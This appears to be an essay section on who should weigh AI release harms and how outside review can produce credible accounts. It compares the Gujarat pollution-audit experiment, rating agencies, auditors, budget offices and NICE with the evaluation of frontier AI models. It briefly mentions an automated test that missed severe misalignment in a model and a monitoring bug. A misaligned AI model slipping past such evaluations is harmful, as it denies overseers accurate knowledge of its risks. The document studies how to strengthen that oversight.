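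Limiting how much any group may lose would cost less than compensating every loss in full. If no low-income group could lose more than 1 percent of its income, people with incomes of $20,000 could lose at most $200. The developer in the example would have to pay $100 to each of the million people who lose, or $100 million in total, before it could release the model. A limit of zero would be much harder to defend, because a loss of $1 for each of those people would block a gain of $1 billion.

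The limit also depends on how one defines a group. *Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* quotes a 2008 proposal by John Graham, another former head of the White House review office, that a life-saving rule should not leave the poor as a group worse off. Suppose the release also saved $70 each for 5 million other people with incomes of $20,000. The poor as a group would gain a net $50 million, so the release would satisfy Graham's limit, even though a million of them would lose $300 each. Defining groups more narrowly protects more people but makes it more likely that some group will exceed the limit because of chance or errors in the data.

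The people exposed to a harm could also be asked about it. The voters who rejected data centres in November 2026 had a real say over a harm they expected to bear. For models, the closest examples concern how AI behaves or what the law requires. In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles and later added one of them, about respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for Claude 3. In Taiwan, roughly 450 citizens deliberated online in March 2024 about fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. That July, the legislature passed a law making platforms responsible for checking who was behind their advertisements.

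These cases show that a public process can change what a developer or a government does. Neither process asked people whether a company should release a model, or how much risk they would accept for which benefits. A representative sample of Americans would also be the wrong group to consent for translators in Brazil. If every affected person had to agree, any one of them could block a release. Under a majority vote, the 10 million winners could outvote the 1 million losers.

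Consent has another weakness when people are paid for it. A poor town may accept a noisy data centre for a sum that a rich town would refuse, because the money matters more to poorer residents. Those residents may be better off for having the choice, but noisy projects will tend to end up in poor towns.

### Who should choose the weight

The US government stopped using weights based on a power of 1.4 because a different president took office, not because of a new study on the value of a dollar. Political choices normally change this way. Research can make a power of 5 look unreasonable, but it cannot determine how much efficiency a voter should give up for the sake of people on low incomes.

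A developer that prepares its own account is therefore no better qualified than others to set the power. It knows its model best, but that doesn't help it decide how much a translator's loss should matter. It also has an interest in which power is used, since its paying customers are usually richer than the people its products harm. It could publish the gains and losses by income group, the totals at several powers, and the power at which the decision changes. If it then goes ahead with a release that fails at every power above 0.75, readers can see that it had to assume a power of 0.75 or lower.

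METR or an auditor could check the incomes, the numbers of people and the arithmetic. They have no mandate to choose the exponent used in the weighting, but they could fairly object if the developer used one exponent for a release that benefited poor people and another for a release that harmed them.

Courts mostly use a power of zero, counting a dollar of loss the same whoever bears it. Damages replace what a victim lost, so if a developer's model put two people out of work for a year, one earning $100,000 and the other $20,000, the developer would owe each of them a year's pay. At a power of 1.4, the smaller loss would count for nearly twice as much as the larger one. Kaplow and Shavell would defend the courts' practice because they think judges should leave redistribution to the tax system. The practice still gives developers and their insurers more reason to prevent harm to high earners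 than to low earners.

A public authority has the best claim to choose the weights, because voters can remove the politicians who set its rules. Legislators could fix the exponent used to weight losses, or a range for it, in law, so that officials could not adjust it to suit a particular release. A government, unlike a developer, can also approve the release and tax the winners. But people in Kenya or the Philippines who lose from an American release have no vote in the United States, and an American authority could give their losses a weight of zero without breaking any promise to its own voters.

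## Which kinds of outside review have produced credible accounts

A public authority could set sensible weights and still reach the wrong answer if nobody caught errors in the developer's estimates. Other fields have tried many ways of checking figures from an interested party. Most of the evidence compares institutions that differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. The main exception is a reform of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which researchers tested in a randomized experiment.

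### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme in Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution board. Under the original scheme, the factory chose the auditor and paid the fee.

The court had added safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Proposals for AI auditing include similar rules on accreditation and rotation, but the safeguards in Gujarat were not enough. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that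 plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind studied, cost about $800. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

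To score an auditor, the researchers took the gap between the auditor's reading a and the engineers' reading b for each pollutant p, and divided it by the pollutant's standard deviation σ, so that they could compare different pollutants:

d<sub>p</sub> = (a<sub>p</sub> − b<sub>p</sub>) / σ<sub>p</sub>

They averaged these gaps for water and for air, then averaged the two results. The more accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

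Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

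"Just below" here means 75 to 100 percent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found 59 percent over it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but the cluster of readings just below the limit shows that some auditors were still making numbers up.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. Better auditors joining the new system therefore cannot explain the whole improvement, since the same firm behaved differently depending on who had chosen it, who paid it and who might check its work.

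Plants in the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also increase the estimate, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings shrinks it by almost half. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* summarizes the result as a 28 percent cut in air and water pollution, which makes the finding on air sound firmer than it is.

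The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the plants that cut their pollution were those furthest above the limits. The pollution board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent when it was more than ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

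### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, back-checks and bonuses, because every plant in the new system got all four. The sample was too small to test each one alone.

There is some weaker evidence about two of the parts. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when the bonuses began at the start of the second year, which suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest. Under the old system, audit firms also reported more accurately after engineers checked one of their plants, although this result is tentative.

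Duflo and colleagues argue that each part would have been weak alone. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business, even with occasional checks. If nobody checks, a well-paid auditor can take the fee and invent the readings. A randomly assigned auditor will still skimp on the work if the fee doesn't cover its cost. This reasoning is plausible, but it comes from economic theory, not from the experiment.

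Gujarat adopted the reform statewide in 2015, using software to assign auditors at random. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* describes random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors, but does not mention the accuracy bonus. The adoption shows that a government can run such a system, but not that it works as well as it did in the experiment. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could fade, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

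AI assessors could copy some of this directly. A second team could repeat a sample of METR's tests on the same version of a model and compare the results. But a back-check could not test the most important estimates, such as the yearly chance of a pandemic, because nobody can go back and measure them. Paying assessors for agreement could also backfire if both teams used the same flawed test, such as the automated one that missed severe misalignment in Hacker-Opus.

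Random assignment would also work differently because there are only a handful of developers and not many more qualified assessors. An assessor needs weeks to learn how a company's systems work, so assignments would have to be long. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial audits for the same reason.

In voluntary carbon markets, as under the old Gujarat arrangement, those being audited choose and pay the auditors. Companies buy credits from projects that promise to reduce emissions, and the projects' developers hire the auditors. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) describes a study by Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles of 95 projects on the largest registry, Verra, that earlier research had identified as greatly overstating their benefits. According to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding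 Carbon Offsets* (2025), Coglianese and Giles blame financial incentives and unconscious bias in the client's favour. Because the sample included only projects already known to be bad, it cannot show how often auditors fail, but it does show that auditing did not keep these projects off the market.

### Six reviewers compared

The table compares reviewers of company and government figures on the points that seemed to matter in Gujarat, and on whether anyone has to respond.

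| | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it may see | Must it publish? | Who must answer it | Does anyone score its record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-rating agencies before 2008 | The borrower | The borrower | What the borrower supplies | No general duty | Nobody | Yes, but with little history for new products |
| US company auditors before 2002 | The company, often its managers | The company | The company's books | A short opinion | The company, which needs a clean opinion | Mostly other audit firms |
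| US company auditors since 2002 | A committee of independent directors | The company | Books and internal controls | A short opinion | The company, as before | A public board inspects a sample of audits |
| Congressional Budget Office | Leaders of the House and Senate | Congress | Data it requests from agencies | Yes, for nearly every bill a full committee approves | Nobody, though budget rules use its figures | Yes, it scores itself |
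| Office for Budget Responsibility | The finance minister, with a parliamentary committee's consent | The Treasury | Government information it reasonably needs | Yes, at least two forecasts a year | Ministers, who explain to Parliament if they disagree | Yes, it scores itself |
| NICE | Health ministers appoint its board | The government and drug companies | The company's evidence and economic model | Yes, without confidential prices | The health service, which must normally fund what it recommends | Not routinely |

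### Rating agencies and company auditors

A credit-rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Before 2008, borrowers chose and paid the main agencies, so a bank that packaged mortgages into securities could pick whichever agency gave the highest rating. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

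We can measure how wrong the agencies were because they gave numerical estimates. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver recounts that Standard & Poor's gave a triple-A collateralized debt obligation, a bundle of other debts, a 0.12 percent chance of defaulting within five years. About 28 percent defaulted, more than 200 times the forecast.

The agencies had little experience with these securities, so some of their errors were honest mistakes. But John Griffin and Dragon Tang (2012) examined 916 such bundles and found that one leading agency had often adjusted its own model's results to give more of a bundle the top rating. The bundles with the largest adjustments were later downgraded the most. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Borrowers paid one agency and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more where the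 agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake.

The same agencies had a much better record on ordinary corporate bonds, even though borrowers paid for those ratings too. Thousands of companies issue such bonds, so an agency loses little revenue if one client leaves, and there are decades of defaults to compare with the ratings. In contrast, a few banks supplied most of the mortgage business, and the products were new. Frontier AI is more like the mortgage business, with a few large clients and no record of the disasters that matter most.

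In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to this kind of security, much as Gujarat now assigns auditors. The final law ordered a study of the idea instead, and borrowers still usually choose and pay the agency.

Company auditors had a similar conflict of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in late 2001 after years of misleading accounts, and Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required the lead partner to rotate every five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audits and punish auditors for bad ones.

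The company still pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, supported requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

There is fairly good evidence that inspections help. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors in foreign countries whose governments would not allow it. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. The countries that refused inspections were not a random sample, so other differences between the countries may explain part of the gap.

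The board's inspectors still find many bad audits. In 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39 percent in 2024, they judged that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion. These figures probably overstate the problem, because inspectors look for risky audits, and an audit with too little evidence can still reach the right conclusion. But before 2002, audit firms mostly reviewed one another, and nobody had comparable figures.

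Firms can also game inspections. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of which audits the board planned to inspect and reworked some of the files. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Like the board's inspections, the back-checks in Gujarat depended on surprise, and repeat tests of an AI model would too.

Even good auditors miss many problems. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors exposed about 10 percent of them, and employees about 17 percent. AI companies that give assessors wide access would therefore still need to protect staff who report problems.

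### Budget watchdogs

Governments have a reason to make optimistic budget forecasts because higher expected tax revenue lets them promise more. Jeffrey Frankel (2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries and found that forecasts made three years ahead overstated the budget balance by an average of 1.5 percent of national income. Chile, where independent panels of experts supply key assumptions, avoided this bias. Roel Beetsma and colleagues (2019) found that European countries with independent fiscal councils had more accurate and less optimistic forecasts. Countries that create such councils may already be more careful, so the councils may not explain the whole difference.

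The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which opened in 1975, estimates what bills would cost the US government but gives no opinion on whether they should pass. In March 2017, under a director whom Republican leaders had chosen, it estimated that their bill to replace the Affordable Care Act would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. Either house of Congress could have voted to remove the director, but neither did. AI assessors have not yet faced an equally direct test of their independence.

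The CBO publishes reviews of its own accuracy. Its forecasts of federal revenue for the coming budget year have been off by roughly 5 percent on average, and its forecasts for six years ahead by about twice that. It has made larger mistakes about new programmes. In 2010 it expected 21 million people to have insurance through the Affordable Care Act's new marketplaces in 2016, about twice the actual number. Sherry Glied and colleagues (2015) found that its early forecasts of the act's effects were still closer than those of many other prominent forecasters.

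Politicians can get a more favorable figure from an honest reviewer by changing what they ask for. In 2025 the CBO estimated that the Senate's tax and spending bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years, compared with existing law, under which many tax cuts would expire. The Senate's Republican leaders chose a baseline in which those tax cuts continued, and against that baseline the same bill appeared to reduce deficits by about $0.5 trillion. The CBO published both figures, so readers could see that the $3.8 trillion difference came from the baseline. An assessor who reviews only the developer's chosen baseline could not give readers the same comparison.

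Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), created in 2010, has a larger role than the CBO because it writes the official forecast. The Treasury and other departments estimate what new policies will cost, and the OBR questions those estimates before deciding whether to endorse them. Ministers still decide which policies to adopt.

In September 2022 the UK government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The price of government debt fell so sharply that the Bank of England had to intervene, and ministers soon reversed most of the cuts. Investors were reacting to the policy itself as well as the missing forecast. But the episode made it riskier to bypass the OBR, and a 2024 law now requires the Treasury to obtain an OBR assessment before announcing very large tax or spending measures.

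The OBR had a legal right to information but did not always receive it. Its October 2024 review found that, before the March budget, the Treasury had not told it about £9.5 billion of pressures on departments' spending. The OBR could not ask about a problem it did not know existed, and Anthropic's missing biological filters escaped notice for the same reason. An assessor needs a rule that requires the company to disclose relevant facts without being asked, as well as to answer questions.

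The OBR also made forecasting errors despite its independence. For years it overestimated the recovery in productivity growth, which made the public finances look healthier than they were. Critics could see that the errors kept going in the same direction because the OBR had published each forecast and its yearly reviews of them. In November 2025 it cut its forecast of long-run productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points to 1 percent a year. That month it also let people download its budget forecast before the chancellor's speech, and its chair resigned on 1 December.

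### NICE and the cost of new drugs

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) is a closer model for reviewing AI releases than the budget watchdogs are, because it compares benefits with costs. Since 1999 it has advised the health service in England on which treatments are worth paying for. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health. For most of its history, it has usually recommended drugs that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY gained.

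The drug's manufacturer prepares the first account, including a model of the drug's costs and benefits. An independent academic group then looks for errors, changes doubtful assumptions and recalculates the result. A committee of doctors, economists, patients' representatives and others decides what to recommend, and publishes a draft for comment. The company can appeal. If the committee recommends the drug, the health service normally has to fund it within three months.

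This process lets NICE use the company's knowledge without accepting its conclusions. Alec Miners and colleagues (2005) compared manufacturers' estimates of their drugs' value for money in early appraisals with those of the academic groups, and found the manufacturers' significantly more favourable. The company can also respond to a poor result by offering a discount, which gives NICE another option to assess, much as a developer might offer restricted access to a model.

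The discounts are usually confidential, and NICE removes them from its published papers, so outsiders often cannot calculate the final cost per QALY. Readers of METR's October assessment of Anthropic similarly could not see most of the evidence. At NICE, though, the academic group and the committee both see the full figures before the decision.

NICE's most serious problem may be the standard it applies, which could lead to a net loss of health even if it assessed every drug accurately. In a *Lancet* study published in December 2024, Huseyin Naci and colleagues estimated that the new drugs NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 had produced 3.75 million QALYs at an extra cost of £75 billion, and that spending the same money on existing care could have produced 5 million. On those figures, the recommendations led to a net loss of 1.25 million years of healthy life. The result depends on an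 estimate that existing care produces a QALY for about £15,000, which other economists dispute.

Ministers have overruled NICE as well. From 2011 the government ran a separate fund for cancer drugs, including drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed, and by 2016 it had spent £1.27 billion. Ajay Aggarwal and colleagues (2017) found that trials showed longer survival for only 18 of the 47 uses they examined. In December 2025 the government agreed, in a medicines deal with the United States, to raise NICE's threshold to between £25,000 and £35,000. Elected ministers have a good claim to decide what a year of healthy life is worth, but they made this decision under pressure from drug companies and another country's trade negotiators. An AI authority's standards could come under the same pressure.

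### Do AI companies act on outside findings?

Honest pollution audits worked in Gujarat because plants expected the regulator to respond to them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) provides some evidence on what happens after outsiders find a problem with an AI model. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, dated from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

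Many of these findings needed no response. The researchers kept 211 that reported a problem with an identifiable model or developer, where the problem might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. They then searched public records for what companies and policymakers had done. They also set criteria in advance for what counted as a significant risk, and 179 findings met those criteria.

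They found no specific and proportionate response from the company for 154 of the 179, or 86 percent. To count, a response had to be a definite step, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the step publicly and say that it was responding to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

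The 86 percent therefore measures public accountability, and companies may have ignored a much smaller share of the problems. A company may fix a flaw without announcing it, especially if the details would help attackers, or announce the fix without crediting the outsider. It may also have found the problem itself. Anthropic, for example, fixed a monitoring bug within 24 hours during METR's three-week trial there. Under the Belfer Center's definition, the fix would count only if Anthropic had documented it publicly and linked it to METR's finding.

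Companies would have had to fix 65 of the 154 problems (42 percent) quietly for the true response rate to pass one half. Nobody outside the companies can rule that out. But a public response can also overstate what a company did, since an announced safeguard may not work. Casper also helped write Brundage and colleagues' proposal for AI auditing, so he has a stake in showing that the present system is weak. However, the definitions are clear enough for a critic to repeat the count.

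Accident investigators keep better track of what happens to their recommendations. The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, but the Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days to those addressed to it. The board publishes the replies and classes each one as acceptable or unacceptable, so anyone can look up what happened to a particular recommendation. The board says that recipients have adopted more than 80 percent of its recommendations. That figure isn't directly comparable with the Belfer Center's, because the board chooses which recommendations to make and judges for itself whether the response is good enough.

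*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. A company would document what it did about each finding and why, and send the record to the assessor and to a body that oversees assessors. The assessor would then retest the system and check that the fix had not broken something else. This process would produce evidence that the fix worked, unlike a public promise to fix a problem, and the company could keep dangerous details confidential.

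### What AI reviewers still lack

None of these institutions has every feature that seems to help, and only the Gujarat reform has been tested in an experiment. The features common among the better reviewers are still a reasonable guide, because reviews tend to fail when one is missing.

Assessors' independence still depends largely on the companies they assess. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's tests and safeguards. Developers carried out 68 percent of the 519 evaluations themselves, and some outside evaluators received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate. In September more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), to call for evaluators with full editorial control and no payment that depends on their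 findings.

The UK AI Security Institute is more independent, because the government funds it and developers do not choose it. But it depends on developers for early access, and Anthropic did not let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

Outside reviewers have gained more freedom to publish. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report without requiring approval of the text, although the report did not mark every place where it left out supporting context. They also warn about exit clauses, which let a developer block unwelcome findings and disclose only that a review took place. Such a clause could keep bad results from the public, as happened when antidepressant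 trials went unpublished.

| Feature | Where it has helped | Is it present in AI in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the reviewed party chooses the reviewer | Gujarat; NICE | Rarely. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their embedded assessors, but government institutes also test some models. |
| The reviewer's income does not depend on pleasing the reviewed party | Gujarat | Partly. METR took no fee from Anthropic, but developers fund some other evaluators. |
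| The reviewer has a legal right to the evidence | OBR; company auditors | In the EU, for the Commission. Elsewhere access is mostly by agreement. |
| The reviewer sees the account before the decision | CBO; NICE | Sometimes. Some assessors test models before release, but METR's review of the February Risk Report came months after Opus 4.6 went on sale. |
| Someone else checks a sample of the reviewer's work | Gujarat; company auditors since 2002 | No public body does this. |
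| The reviewer publishes its findings without needing permission | CBO; OBR | Partly. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can remove evidence from them. |
| Someone has to respond to the findings | NICE; US accident investigation | Not in public, as a rule. OpenAI has a protocol for disputes with its assessors. |
| Someone compares the reviewer's estimates with what happened | Gujarat; CBO; OBR | Not routinely, although METR publishes some estimates that people could score later. |
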